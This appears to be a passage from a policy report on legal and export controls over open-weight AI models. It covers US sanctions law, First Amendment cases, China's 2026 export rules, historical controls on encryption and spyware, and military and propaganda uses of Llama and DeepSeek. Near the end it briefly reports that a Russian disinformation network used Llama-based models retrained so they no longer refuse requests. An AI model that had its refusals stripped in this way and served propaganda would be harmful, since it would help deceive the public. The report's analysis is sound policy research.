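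The government can also ask developers to limit a release voluntarily. Mayer Brown reports that in June 2026 another developer, at the government's request, released its new models first to a small group of trusted partners. A similar request could delay an open release if the developer agreed.

Once the weights are public, BIS's remaining authority is over people. For example, its controls on American support for foreign military intelligence still apply when the model itself is outside the EAR. These controls can deny an agency skilled help from Americans, but the agency will still have the model.

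### Why sanctions stop at informational materials

OFAC can forbid Americans to deal with a Russian arms maker or an Iranian ministry, but it is less clear whether it can forbid an American developer to publish model weights because such a party might download them.

The obstacle is the Berman Amendment to IEEPA. Congress added it in 1988 to stop presidents from using embargoes against books, films and music, and widened it in 1994. As amended, it bars the president from regulating or prohibiting, "directly or indirectly", the import or export of information or informational materials. The exemption applies whether or not the exchange is commercial and "regardless of format or medium of transmission". The statute's open-ended list of examples includes photographs, compact discs and news wire feeds.

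A weights file arguably belongs on the list, because it is a set of numbers in digital form that people copy as they would a recording or a dataset. But most users want a model for what it does when they run it, and Congress was thinking of works that people read, watch or listen to.

OFAC reads the exemption narrowly. Its Iran regulations withhold the exemption from three kinds of dealing that matter here:

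- materials that did not fully exist when the transaction took place
- substantive alterations or improvements to existing materials
- exports of software that is subject to the EAR.

Suppose a US developer posts a finished model and an Iranian ministry downloads it. The developer can argue that the exemption applies because it exported existing informational material. If one of the developer's engineers then retrains the model on the ministry's documents, that argument fails, because the engineer has supplied a service and altered the material.

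The exemption therefore depends partly on export law. Published weights are not subject to the EAR, so OFAC's limit on software does not apply to them. If BIS brought them back under the EAR, OFAC could argue that they had lost the exemption. The statute itself excludes some materials that the government controls for reasons such as national security, but it identifies them by citing sections of an older export law that Congress repealed in 2018. A court would have to decide what those citations now mean.

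Two federal courts have already relied on the word "indirectly" in ruling against the government. When the first Trump administration tried to restrict TikTok in 2020, it argued that it was regulating only business transactions, such as app-store distribution and web hosting. The courts rejected the argument because cutting off those services would also have cut off the videos that users exchanged. By the same reasoning, an IEEPA order forbidding a US website to host a weights file could be an indirect restriction on the file. But the TikTok rulings concerned videos and messages, and a judge could decide that a working AI model is a different kind of thing.

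### Software that nobody controls

Blocking sanctions, which the president can impose under IEEPA, also apply only to property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, a federal appeals court ruled in November 2024 that some software cannot be property under the act.

The case was about Tornado Cash, a set of programs on the Ethereum blockchain that pool cryptocurrency deposits so outsiders cannot easily trace who withdrew what. OFAC sanctioned it in August 2022, after North Korean hackers used it to launder hundreds of millions of dollars. Joseph Van Loon and five other users sued.

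The plaintiffs' argument rested on how the Tornado Cash programs worked. In 2020, the developers had made the main ones immutable, so nobody, including the developers, could change or remove them or keep anyone from using them. The Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit held that property must be capable of being owned, and that a person who cannot exclude anyone from a thing does not own it. The judges also noted that North Korean hackers could still use the programs despite the sanctions. They left it to Congress to update the sanctions statute, which dates from 1977. OFAC removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list in March 2025.

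Published weights resemble these programs in that the developer cannot keep anyone from running a model after thousands of people have downloaded it. An OFAC listing of the model itself, rather than the company behind it, would therefore face a serious challenge.

The comparison is imperfect, though. Tornado Cash's immutable programs exist on a shared blockchain, whereas each copy of a model sits on a computer whose owner can refuse to share it. Developers also usually claim rights in their weights and attach licence terms. The court confined its ruling to programs that nobody can alter, but a developer can edit or delete its own page on Hugging Face. The decision binds lower courts only in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi.

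*Van Loon* does not protect a developer that OFAC lists by name. The developer's bank accounts, contracts and paid services are ordinary property, and OFAC can block them wherever US law applies. OFAC can also designate the people who run the company.

### Are weights speech?

If BIS or Congress required a licence to publish weights, developers would probably invoke the First Amendment's protection of speech. The nearest precedents are two 1990s lawsuits over encryption source code.

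When Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, the government told him he needed an export licence. In May 1999 a panel of the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit ruled two to one in his favour. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain their ideas to each other, so a licence requirement restrained speech before it took place. Officials also had almost unlimited discretion to refuse, faced no firm deadline in some cases, and did not have to defend a refusal in court.

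The Ninth Circuit panel's opinion in *Bernstein* is influential but not binding, though people often cite it as having settled that code is speech. The full court agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the opinion. The government then loosened its encryption rules in January 2000, and the appeals court never ruled again.

*Junger v. Daley* is firmer authority for a narrower point. Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs on his website. Officials let him export a printed textbook chapter containing such code but required a licence for the electronic version. In April 2000, the Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court added that because code also makes computers do things, national security could justify restricting it. It sent the case back to the lower court without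 deciding whether the licence requirement was constitutional.

Weights have some of the features that mattered in these cases. Researchers publish them so that others can study them, test the researchers' claims and build on the work. Developers' choices about training data and desired behaviour affect every answer a model gives. A licence requirement would also apply at the moment of publication, when courts are most suspicious of government control.

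The main difference is that people don't write the weights and can't read them. Bernstein's colleagues could learn his method by reading his program, but someone who opened a weights file would see billions of numbers and learn almost nothing without running the model or using special tools. That makes weights closer to object code, the machine-readable form of a program. The Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit considered object code in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a case about software that unlocked DVDs. The court accepted that the code was speech but upheld an order against posting it because the order targeted what the software did.

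A court that followed *Corley* would ask whether the government had an important reason for the control and had restricted no more speech than necessary. Preventing a hostile state from getting help with biological weapons would easily qualify as important. The government would find it harder to show that the control prevented this, particularly if similar weights were already available. In 1979, a federal judge temporarily stopped *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper had published much the same information.

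In October 2026 Vagle recommended that any licensing regime include speech protections, whether or not weights are speech. This is prudent because without them a court could strike down the whole regime years after developers and officials had begun to rely on it.

The Supreme Court set out such protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case. The censor must decide within a short, fixed time, a court must be able to review a refusal promptly, and the government must carry the burden of proof. A similar licensing regime for weights would also need clear criteria. A rule that required a licence for models above a stated level of ability in specified dangerous fields would leave officials less room for arbitrary refusals than one that referred only to "national security".

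Existing export law would need considerable change to meet this standard. The Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS's decisions from ordinary judicial review, although a developer could still bring a constitutional claim. A new statute would be more likely than a BIS letter to survive such a claim. In January 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned, and gave considerable weight to Congress's judgement about the security risk. But that law was aimed at a foreign adversary's control of a company, and a licence requirement for American developers would be harder to defend.

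### China's Announcement No. 48

Chinese developers publish many of the strongest open-weight models, and the Chinese government has more power over them than Washington does. Cheung and Wang report that China's Ministry of Commerce had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI by early July 2026 to discuss limits on their most advanced models. On 16 October, that ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement No. 48, which combines a duty that took effect immediately with a draft for public comment (商务部 [Ministry of Commerce], 2026).

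Since 16 October, anyone exporting a technology listed in the announcement's annex must first register the transaction in a ministry database. This applies when a Chinese owner transfers the technology to a foreign party, licenses it for use abroad or comes under foreign ownership or control, and in any other case the ministry specifies. It also applies to exports that were already under way. The exporter must give details of both parties, the destination, the technology, its purpose and the expected price. Companies judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list, according to the ministry's answers to questions, reproduced in 金融界's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). Registration gives the ministry information but is not a licence. The requirement lasts until a revised catalogue takes effect.

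The draft would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's catalogue of technologies whose export it prohibits or restricts. The public had until 15 November to comment. For a restricted technology, an exporter would need a licence. A large model would be restricted if it met any one of three tests:

- its training took 10^26 operations
- it has 2 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up its weights
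- it ranks among the top ten models in the world.

The limit on operations is the one the United States used in 4E091. Developers can work out a model's operations and parameters before releasing it, but its rank depends on what everyone else has released and can change within weeks. The ranking test could also catch a small, efficient model that falls below both numerical limits.

Prohibited technologies could not be exported at all. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), from the state newspaper Global Times, gives as examples the core technologies of models trained on key sensitive national data and of AI agents that serve national defence or critical infrastructure.

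The draft controls would not cover material that developers have already made public, whether by open release or in academic papers. Moonshot uploaded the full weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July, so the draft would not restrict them, regardless of how the model scored on the three tests. It could still cover Moonshot's unpublished training methods.

The ministry says the test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026), published by the state news agency Xinhua, reports how the ministry would apply this test to the different ways of offering a restricted model abroad. The table sets out the results.

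| What the Chinese developer does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Offers the model through an API, app, website or online software | Not a technology export |
| Puts a lightweight version on users' own devices | Not a technology export |
| Runs the model in its own cloud abroad | Export, eligible for an automatic licence |
| Installs the model locally for a foreign customer | Export, licence needed |
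| Makes the technology open source | Export, eligible for an automatic licence |
| Shares material that is already public | Outside the controls |

This is nearly the reverse of the American position in 2026. BIS does not control published weights, but its June order to Anthropic treated access to a hosted model as an export. The Chinese draft treats the transfer of weights as an export and does not restrict hosted access. A Russian company could keep using a restricted Chinese model over the internet, but a Chinese developer could not install the model on the company's servers without a licence.

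### Whether a first open release would need a Chinese licence

The most natural reading of the ministry's answers is that a developer would need a licence to publish a restricted model for the first time, and that the ministry would grant it more or less on filing. The answers list open-sourcing among the technology exports that qualify for automatic licensing, and there would be nothing to license if a first release were outside the controls. The exclusion for public material does not settle whether a first release needs a licence, because new weights are not public until the developer posts them. Once they are public, nobody would need a licence to pass them on.

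Developers have begun to register their open releases. On 22 October, an account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV announced that DeepSeek and another developer, MiniMax, had completed registration for open release and for licensing abroad, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). 财联社's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026) reports that MiniMax's registration covers some recent models and some that it has yet to release. Both companies finished the process in less than a week, which suggests that registration is not yet a serious barrier. But state media chose these examples to reassure foreign customers, and news outlets would be less likely to report an application that the ministry had delayed.

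The registration form is poorly suited to an open release. Registrants fill in who will receive the technology, in which country and at what price, but a developer that posts weights for everyone has no particular recipient and charges nothing.

If developers have to file for an automatic licence before publishing, officials also learn of a release while they can still stop it, though Beijing may not intend to use that power at present. The ministry says it will adjust the catalogue as technology develops. Cheung and Wang describe a stricter proposal from Chen Bing of Nankai University, which would require frontier open-source technology to pass a security assessment before export and would normally keep the most sensitive technology unpublished. China could move towards that scheme by withdrawing automatic licensing for certain models. How much this would hurt Russia, Iran or North Korea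 depends on which other models they could get.

The most uncertain cases are general-purpose models with strong hacking skills. The draft would prohibit the export of AI technology for generating and mutating malicious code, and restrict AI technology for finding software vulnerabilities. Both descriptions could be read as covering only specialised tools, or as also covering capable general models, which can do both kinds of work. If officials applied the prohibition to a general model, its developer could not publish the weights, because automatic licensing is available only for restricted technologies.

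## What earlier controls on software achieved

Governments tried to restrict the spread of software long before AI models became a security concern. The United States limited exports of strong encryption in the 1990s, dozens of countries placed export controls on spyware in 2013, and from 2019 US sanctions led the main code-sharing website to block some foreign programmers from part of its service.

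### Strong encryption in the 1990s

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The key is a number, and each bit added to its length doubles the possible values an eavesdropper has to try. A 40-bit key has about a trillion, few enough for a government's computers in the 1990s to try them all.

Before 1996 the State Department controlled encryption products with keys longer than 40 bits as munitions, according to the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology*. Late that year the Clinton administration moved non-military encryption to the Commerce Department. Manufacturers could then export 56-bit software if they submitted a plan for products with key recovery, a built-in way for the authorities to obtain the key. Many software companies made two editions of their programs, a strong one for Americans and a weak one for everybody else. Even 56 bits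 gave limited protection, and in 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in under three days.

The export limits did not stop the spread abroad of PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), an email encryption program that the American programmer Phil Zimmermann wrote in 1991. Zimmermann gave it to friends, somebody posted it online, and people abroad soon had copies. From 1992 it used a Swiss cipher with 128-bit keys. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for three years and closed the case in 1996 without charges. For a later version, PGP's supporters printed the source code in books, which the export rules did not cover. Volunteers in Europe then scanned more than 6,000 pages and rebuilt the working program from them.

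Foreign companies also wrote their own encryption software. Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999), in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, counted 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States, including Russia and Iran. That was 149 more products than in December 1997. At least 167 of the 805 used ciphers stronger than the 56-bit standard. The researchers judged foreign and American products to be comparable in average quality. Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry-backed group that campaigned against the export limits, paid for part of the work. The count does not show how many people used each product.

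Some of these companies made money by strengthening encryption that the export rules had weakened. German banks could not get strong encryption in American browsers, so a new German firm, Brokat, sold it to them. By 1998 Brokat had half of the European internet banking market, according to a US advisory committee quoted by Hoffman and colleagues. Baltimore Technologies, an Irish firm, sold software that passed a 40-bit export browser's traffic through 128-bit encryption.

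Other evidence suggests that encryption controls had some effect. In 1996 the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency (NSA) found that American software still dominated world markets. They also thought the controls might have discouraged American companies from improving the security of ordinary programs, which suggests that many people abroad ended up with weaker protection. In 2001 the Commerce Department, assessing its own policy, still maintained that encryption controls could be very effective because a small group of companies supplied much of the world's cryptography. But Wolfe's *The Myth of Superiority of American Encryption Products* called the 56-bit limit futile because strong foreign products were easy to get.

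Both could be right about different users. Someone who used the software that came with a computer got weak encryption, while a foreign ministry that wanted strong encryption could download PGP or buy a non-American product. No public figures show how much more foreign traffic American intelligence could read because of the limits, so outsiders cannot measure the benefit.

In January 2000 the government gave way and allowed companies to export encryption with keys of any length to most private customers abroad after a technical review. Programmers could post open source code if they notified the government. The rules still required a lot of paperwork. FindLaw's *Problems Remain with New Rules Liberalizing Export of Software Products* criticized them for defining even "publicly available" in long and convoluted terms.

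The weak editions caused security problems long after the limits ended. When a browser connects to a website, the two agree on an encryption method that both support. Many servers continued to accept export-grade methods so that old foreign browsers could still connect. In March 2015 researchers published an attack called FREAK, in which an attacker between the browser and the website altered the browser's opening message to request export-grade encryption, and then broke the weak key.

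The FREAK attack threatened more than a third of websites with trusted certificates, including the NSA's own, according to Virus Bulletin's *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s security* (2015). Logjam, a similar flaw announced two months later, affected 8.4 per cent of the top million sites, as TechRadar's *HTTPS exploit ready to terrorise thousands of websites and mail servers* reported. A third attack, DROWN, followed in 2016 and worked against a quarter of popular sites, according to the cryptographer Nadia Heninger's slides, *The legacy of export-grade cryptography in the 21st century*. These figures count vulnerable sites, and how many attackers exploited them is unknown. Sites were repaired quickly once the flaws were known. Threatpost reported after DROWN that only about 1 per cent of servers still accepted the keys that Logjam relied on.

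### Spyware and the companies that sell it

The spyware that governments buy breaks into a phone and copies its messages, calls and location records. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of countries that coordinate their export controls on arms and dual-use goods. In 2013 its members added the systems that create, deliver and operate such spyware to their common list, which each member has to put into its own law. The United States adopted the spyware controls only in 2021, because security researchers objected that an earlier draft would have stopped them from reporting software flaws across borders.

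Spyware vendors got around the new rules. Some states never joined the arrangement, others enforced it loosely, and vendors relocated when one country became stricter, according to the Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026). QuaDream, an Israeli vendor, set up a subsidiary outside Israel to reach European customers. *Mythical Beasts and where to find them* (Messieh, 2024) mapped 435 companies, investors and other participants in 42 countries. The Atlantic Council's *Mythical Beasts* (2025) covered 561 in 46 countries, though part of the increase came from older participants that the first survey had missed. Schneier's *Surveying the Global Spyware Market* highlights the finding that twenty new American investors entered the industry in 2024, while Washington was imposing sanctions on parts of it.

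Blacklisting individual companies had a more visible effect. In November 2021 BIS put NSO Group, the Israeli maker of the Pegasus spyware, on the Entity List. Kevin Wolf, a former head of export administration at the Commerce Department, said in Akin Gump's *Kevin Wolf Quoted by Washington Post and Reuters* that many companies refuse to deal with a listed firm at all because that is cheaper than working out what the law allows.

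In 2022 the American defence contractor L3Harris held talks to buy NSO's technology, but they collapsed after the Biden administration warned of security risks. NSO lost $9 million in 2023 and $12 million in 2024, according to The Washington Post's *Pegasus spyware maker rebuffed in efforts to get off trade blacklist* (2025). Ynetnews' *Former US ambassador to Israel named chair of spyware firm NSO Group* reports that American investors agreed in October 2025 to buy the company for tens of millions of dollars, far less than the $500 million its lenders had once advanced.

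The listing was only one cause of NSO's losses. NSO took on the debt in a buyout before 2021, WhatsApp had been suing it since 2019, and a 2023 executive order largely closed the US government market to it. The losses also did not last. Calcalist reported that NSO was close to breaking even or slightly profitable by the time of the sale. Panagiotopoulos (2026) notes in *Will NSO's US Lobbying Pay Off Under Trump?* that American ownership could make the listing redundant, since the Entity List covers only foreign companies.

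NSO's customers still had a working product. In October 2026 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, confirmed that Pegasus had infected a phone belonging to Vladan Đokić earlier that year. Đokić, the rector of the University of Belgrade, had backed Serbia's anti-corruption protests. Otto (2026) reports in *Spyware found on devices belonging to prominent Serbian critics as elections loom* that the infection needed no click or other action by the user.

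Predator, a rival product from the Intellexa group of companies, has a similar record. Recorded Future (2025), a security firm, found that Predator activity fell significantly after US sanctions and a series of public exposures, then picked up again. The ICIJ's *Predator spyware firm Intellexa resurgent after U.S. sanctions* reports that Predator appeared to be operating in more than a dozen countries. Activity was still below its earlier level when Recorded Future traced a new customer to Mozambique, according to CyberScoop's *Predator spyware activity surfaces in new places with new tricks*.

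Researchers measure this activity by finding the servers and web domains that the spyware uses, so a vendor that hides them better seems less active than it is. The Record's *Researchers find Predator spyware is being used in several countries, including Iraq* (2025) warns that new ways of naming domains may have concealed some of the use. The exposures and the sanctions came close together, so nobody can say how much of the fall in activity each caused.

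Sanctions on a spyware firm can hurt its customers because they continue to depend on the firm. Phone makers repair the flaws that spyware exploits, so a vendor has to find new ones. According to Starks (2026), in *Polish prime minister Donald Tusk alleges NSO Group access to eavesdropping*, Amnesty International analyzed NSO's internal documents and found that the company runs the delivery and relay systems for its Pegasus spyware and monitors its customers' installations. NSO says that only its clients operate the system. If Amnesty is right, a government with a copy of Pegasus but no contract could not use it for long.

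### Sanctions on code-sharing platforms

GitHub, which Microsoft owns, is a website where programmers store code and work on it together. In July 2019 it blocked private projects and paid accounts in Iran, Syria and Crimea to comply with US sanctions. Public projects stayed open to everyone, as its chief executive said in GeekWire's *Microsoft-owned GitHub restricts accounts* (2019). Blocked users could regain access to a private project by making it public, according to GitHub's *Global software collaboration in the face of sanctions* (2019). In January 2021 GitHub announced in *Advancing developer freedom* that it had obtained a US licence to offer its full service in Iran.

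Fan, Hovhannisyan and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Sanctions on GitHub Developers and Activities*, followed 5,743 users in Iran who had joined GitHub before the restrictions. About 34 per cent stopped contributing while the restrictions were in force, and 96 per cent of those came back afterwards. The researchers conclude that most of those who kept contributing found ways around the sanctions.

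The figures support a weaker conclusion than that. The researchers excluded everyone with no activity in 2022, so the sample left out people who had quit GitHub for good and was almost certain to show a high rate of return. Many of those who kept using GitHub may not have evaded the restrictions, because they could lawfully use public projects. In the study's comparison of countries, average growth in activity was lower in Iran than in Russia, Greece, Kenya and Hong Kong in 2020, and higher than in three of the four in 2021, after the licence. This is consistent with a modest effect that ended with the restrictions, but Iran had also trailed all four in 2018, before the restrictions began.

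GitHub now offers only free public projects in Crimea and nothing in North Korea. It does not allow exports of Copilot, its AI coding assistant, to Russia, Iran or North Korea without authorisation, although Iranians can use the rest of the site. The company uses sources such as internet addresses and payment history to work out where users are.

A platform can also disrupt shared work by removing contributors. *In War and Peace* (Kula and Treude, 2022) describes one case in which GitHub suspended some Russian developers' accounts. Their contributions to a software library, including comments and proposed changes, disappeared without warning to its maintainers. GitHub later restored them.

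In October 2024 the managers of Linux, the open-source operating system that runs most of the world's servers, removed 11 Russians from the list of maintainers, the people who review changes to its core. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, said nobody would reverse the decision, according to The Record's *Linux creator approves de-listing of several kernel maintainers associated with Russia*. In *Goodbye from a Linux community volunteer*, Bottomley (2024) explained to one of the 11 that, according to the legal advice, nobody whose employer was under US Treasury sanctions could stay on the list. Bottomley hoped the removals would satisfy the Treasury, so that the project would not also have to remove code the Russians had already written.

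Because of the removal, Russian companies lost influence over future versions of Linux and some direct contact with other developers. They can still download, run and modify it. No study has measured whether Russian work on Linux became slower or worse.

### How far the comparison with AI models holds

Opponents of AI controls often cite the earlier controls on encryption. CEPA reports that the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, uses them to warn against export controls on open-source technology in general. The comparison is weakest on the cost of making a substitute. One programmer could write the encryption program PGP at home from published mathematics, and by 1999 companies in 35 countries had encryption products of their own. Training a frontier model takes thousands of advanced chips, and only a handful of companies, most of them American or Chinese, make the best models. The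 spread of encryption is therefore poor evidence that many countries will soon build an equivalent of whatever the United States withholds.

However, a state needs only one supplier if that supplier publishes its model weights. The supply of substitutes therefore depends on a few companies and the governments that have authority over them, which makes it less secure than the supply of encryption was.

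The lesson about copying does apply to AI models. PGP fitted on a floppy disk, while the weights of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B take up about 810 gigabytes in their original form, but a one-gigabit-per-second internet connection can transfer them in under two hours. Prosecuting Zimmermann would not have brought back any copies of PGP, and removing the Russian maintainers did not take any copies of Linux out of Russia.

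The encryption program PGP worked on any home computer, and one copy gave its user full protection. The largest AI models, however, need specialised machines, so chip controls can still limit how much use a state gets from weights it has downloaded.

Spyware is the closer precedent for hosted models, because the customer depends on a supplier that has to keep providing the service. Pressure on NSO and Intellexa reduced both companies' business. The Atlantic Council argues that lists of companies and countries go out of date because firms can set up subsidiaries elsewhere. This problem applies more to AI buyers than to sellers. A frontier developer cannot easily move its data centres and thousands of staff out of reach of US law, but a Chinese customer can register a company in Singapore about as cheaply as QuaDream could open its foreign subsidiary.

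The FREAK attack has no close parallel in AI models. It worked because two computers had to agree on an encryption method, and an attacker could push them towards the weakest one they shared. Exporting a weaker model would not make a stronger domestic model easier to break.

Models also go out of date, unlike good encryption. The 128-bit cipher in the PGP of 1992 would still keep a message secret today, so the controls could never have done more than delay access to it by a few years. A state that downloads a model in 2026 will be behind by 2027 unless somebody publishes a better one, so a control renewed for each generation of models could keep it behind. This helps if the danger is a rival with better models than one's own, but not if it is a particular ability that the downloaded model already has, such as finding flaws in a power station's control systems.

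## How adversary states have used openly available models

When a state runs downloaded weights on a closed network, the developer has no record of that use. Outsiders learn of it only if the state or its suppliers disclose it, or if an opponent discovers it.

The evidence varies in strength. A research paper or patent shows that somebody built or proposed a system, and a procurement notice shows that a military unit wanted to buy one, but neither proves that soldiers used it. A fielded system is one that investigators have found in use, for example on a server or in the wreckage of a drone. Official allegations may be well founded, but governments often keep the proof secret.

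Much of the public evidence on China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), consists of papers, patents and notices. Haver (2025), in *Artificial Eyes*, a study for Recorded Future, warns that developers and sellers of military AI tools have an incentive to exaggerate what the tools can do. The most sensitive projects are also the least likely to appear in a public database. The public evidence therefore probably overstates how well the tools work and omits some of the most important ones.

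### ChatBIT and other Chinese military uses of Llama

In June 2024 six Chinese researchers, some from two institutes of the PLA's Academy of Military Science, published a paper on a military chatbot called ChatBIT. The paper attracted little attention abroad until November, when Reuters described it in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Dawn, 2024).

The researchers built ChatBIT by fine-tuning a 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama on 100,000 records of military dialogue. They wanted it to gather and process intelligence and answer questions from officers making operational decisions. They reported that it outperformed some other models that were about 90 per cent as capable as GPT-4, but did not say how they had measured this or whether anyone had put the tool into service. According to Haver, the same researchers warned that current language models invent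 facts too often for direct use in analysing public sources.

Meta replied that any PLA use of its models was unauthorised. It also said that a single, outdated version of Llama was irrelevant given that China was investing more than a trillion dollars in AI. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, called the 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens, or fragments of text, used to train most models.

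Pineau's comparison understates what the researchers gained from Llama. A model learns its general language skills from those trillions of tokens, and Meta had already paid for that training. Fine-tuning takes far less data, so 100,000 records could be enough to change how the model answers military questions. It is unclear whether they made ChatBIT useful, and Reuters could not confirm its abilities.

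Accounts differ on which version of Llama the researchers used. Haver says it was Llama 13B, while RSIS's *ChatBIT and the Militarisation of Open-Source AI* (2025) says it was Llama 2 13B. The first Llama reached the public through a leak, but Meta released Llama 2 openly in July 2023. The Chinese company Baichuan published an open-weight model of the same size that month, so the researchers could probably have built something similar without Meta's model.

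Other military-linked researchers used Llama. Dawn reports that two researchers at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China, a state-owned aircraft maker, wrote about using Llama 2 to train strategies for jamming enemy electronics from the air. Haver describes an October 2024 patent application in which the PLA's National University of Defense Technology proposed processing satellite images with two small Llama models.

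In a December 2024 application, the Academy of Military Science proposed a tool for turning English-language websites into Chinese news briefs. The applicants mentioned Llama, three Chinese model families, and BLOOM, a model from an international research project. Older software could translate a page or search it for keywords, but it was poor at writing readable summaries of many pages. A language model is therefore a real improvement for this task, although the applicants' list suggests that no particular model was essential.

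### DeepSeek and Qwen in military purchasing

DeepSeek published its V3 model in December 2024 and its R1 model in January 2025. The first PLA and defence-industry procurement records to mention DeepSeek date from that February, and Haver found more than 150 references by late May, some of them to the same document. DeepSeek appeared far more often than Alibaba's Qwen or Zhipu's GLM. (Zhipu is the former name of Z.AI.)

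In October 2025 Reuters published a larger review of papers, patents and purchasing records, which the Taipei Times (2025) carried. Its reporters saw a dozen PLA tenders from that year that indicated use of DeepSeek and one that referred to Qwen. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, counted dozens of procurement documents over six months that explicitly requested DeepSeek-based tools. All three counts draw on similar records, so they should not be added together. They are also small compared with the roughly 25,000 notices the PLA's purchasing platform posts every day.

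The requests cover a wide range of work. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (McFaul and Bresnick, April 2026) describes several. In August 2025 one unit wanted DeepSeek to translate documents, extract information from them and analyse flight paths. Others wanted it for commanding groups of unmanned vehicles and for propaganda and "psychological attack". In March 2025 a unit in Anhui Province asked for a cyber range (a practice network for hackers) that would work with DeepSeek and support "intelligent attack".

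Two committees of the US House of Representatives reported newer requests in November 2026, according to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026). In January 2026 the PLA sought servers for a command system that would support development with Qwen and DeepSeek. In May it asked for comments on a project to write software and build AI agents with DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi and MiniMax's models. All four had to run on an internal military network with no internet connection. A July notice for a cyber range shared some phrases with the Anhui notice, so the two may concern the same project.

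The condition in the May request explains much of the military appeal of open weights. Researchers in a PLA intelligence and cyber-warfare unit wrote that third-party models were unsuitable for classified information, according to a Reuters report carried by MyJoyOnline. The army can avoid that problem by running an open-weight model on its own machines.

Some requests have led to contracts. Cheung and Lau found that private companies had won most of the PLA contracts for tools that incorporate DeepSeek. Haver reports that TRS, a Chinese data company, told shareholders that customers for its intelligence model included "multiple defense departments" and two PLA universities. TRS had adopted a DeepSeek model as a foundation for its products in April 2024. If the company's account is accurate, parts of the PLA have moved beyond expressing interest, though delivery to a university is weaker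 evidence than use by a command in the field.

In February 2025, the Chinese state-owned arms maker Norinco unveiled the P60, a vehicle that can carry out combat-support operations autonomously at 50 kilometres an hour. Chinese officials promoted it as an example of the military use of DeepSeek. Norinco did not respond to Reuters' questions about its military use of AI, and Reuters could not establish whether all the products in the records it reviewed had been built.

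The two House committees alleged, with "moderate confidence", that a PLA cyber-intelligence unit had a channel to Zhipu. They based this on several visits to the company's headquarters by people associated with the unit, but did not say what the visitors discussed. They did not claim to have found DeepSeek in a live military operation. One of the two, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), also cites public reports that an attacker broke into several large South Korean financial institutions in autumn 2026 with a Chinese-made hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. Anyone can download such a tool, so its origin is not evidence that the Chinese state carried out the attack.

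### What the models added for the Chinese military

Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said that their DeepSeek-powered system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a task they estimated would have taken human planners 48 hours. Reuters could not verify either figure.

Even if both are right, the comparison shows little about DeepSeek. Armies have run large numbers of simulated battles on computers for decades, so the fair comparison is with older simulation software rather than with people. The claimed speed of about 200 scenarios a second is also too fast for a large model to have reasoned through each one at length. Conventional code probably did most of the calculation, and the model may have set up the scenarios or explained the results.

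The PLA wanted many of these functions before DeepSeek became popular. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, examined thousands of the PLA's AI requests from 2023 and 2024 and found demand for software that supports commanders' decisions, improves sensors and combines data from different sources. Language models are most likely to improve the parts of this work that involve text, such as translating intercepted messages or summarising reports. Smaller specialised models have been good at recognising tanks in photographs for years.

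PLA researchers have their own doubts about DeepSeek's models. Cheung and Lau cite experts at an artillery and air defence academy who considered R1 too large for small unmanned vehicles. They thought the more compact V3 reasoned less deeply and sometimes gave dangerous tactical advice, such as overly aggressive target assignments. Defence institutes also reported that response times were unreliable on poor networks and that tests used too few samples. China's police, who are trying out DeepSeek for surveillance, still use it mostly to draft documents.

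Requests that name a Chinese model may still involve American weights. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen of Nvidia's export-controlled H100 chips to support research with "DeepSeek-70B" and Qwen-32B, according to McFaul and Bresnick. "DeepSeek-70B" is probably a model that DeepSeek made by training Meta's Llama 3.3 on answers from R1. DeepSeek published a similar 32-billion-parameter version built on Qwen, so the laboratory had an alternative with no American weights.

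### Russian propaganda, malware and drones

The best-documented Russian case is CopyCop, a network of fake news websites, some of which imitate outlets such as the BBC. According to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia spreads AI-generated disinformation by imitating Western news outlets*, Recorded Future assessed the network as "likely aligned with the Russian government", partly because the sites used Russian servers and because known Russian propaganda outlets spread their articles. The network was publishing more than 19,000 articles a month.

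In September 2025, Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* reported evidence that the operators of CopyCop, a Russian fake-news network, were generating text with their own copies of models based on Meta's Llama 3 rather than relying on Western AI services. Cyber Security News' *Russian Fake-News Network CopyCop Added 200+ New Websites* names two likely candidates, both available on Hugging Face, that independent developers had retrained to no longer refuse requests.

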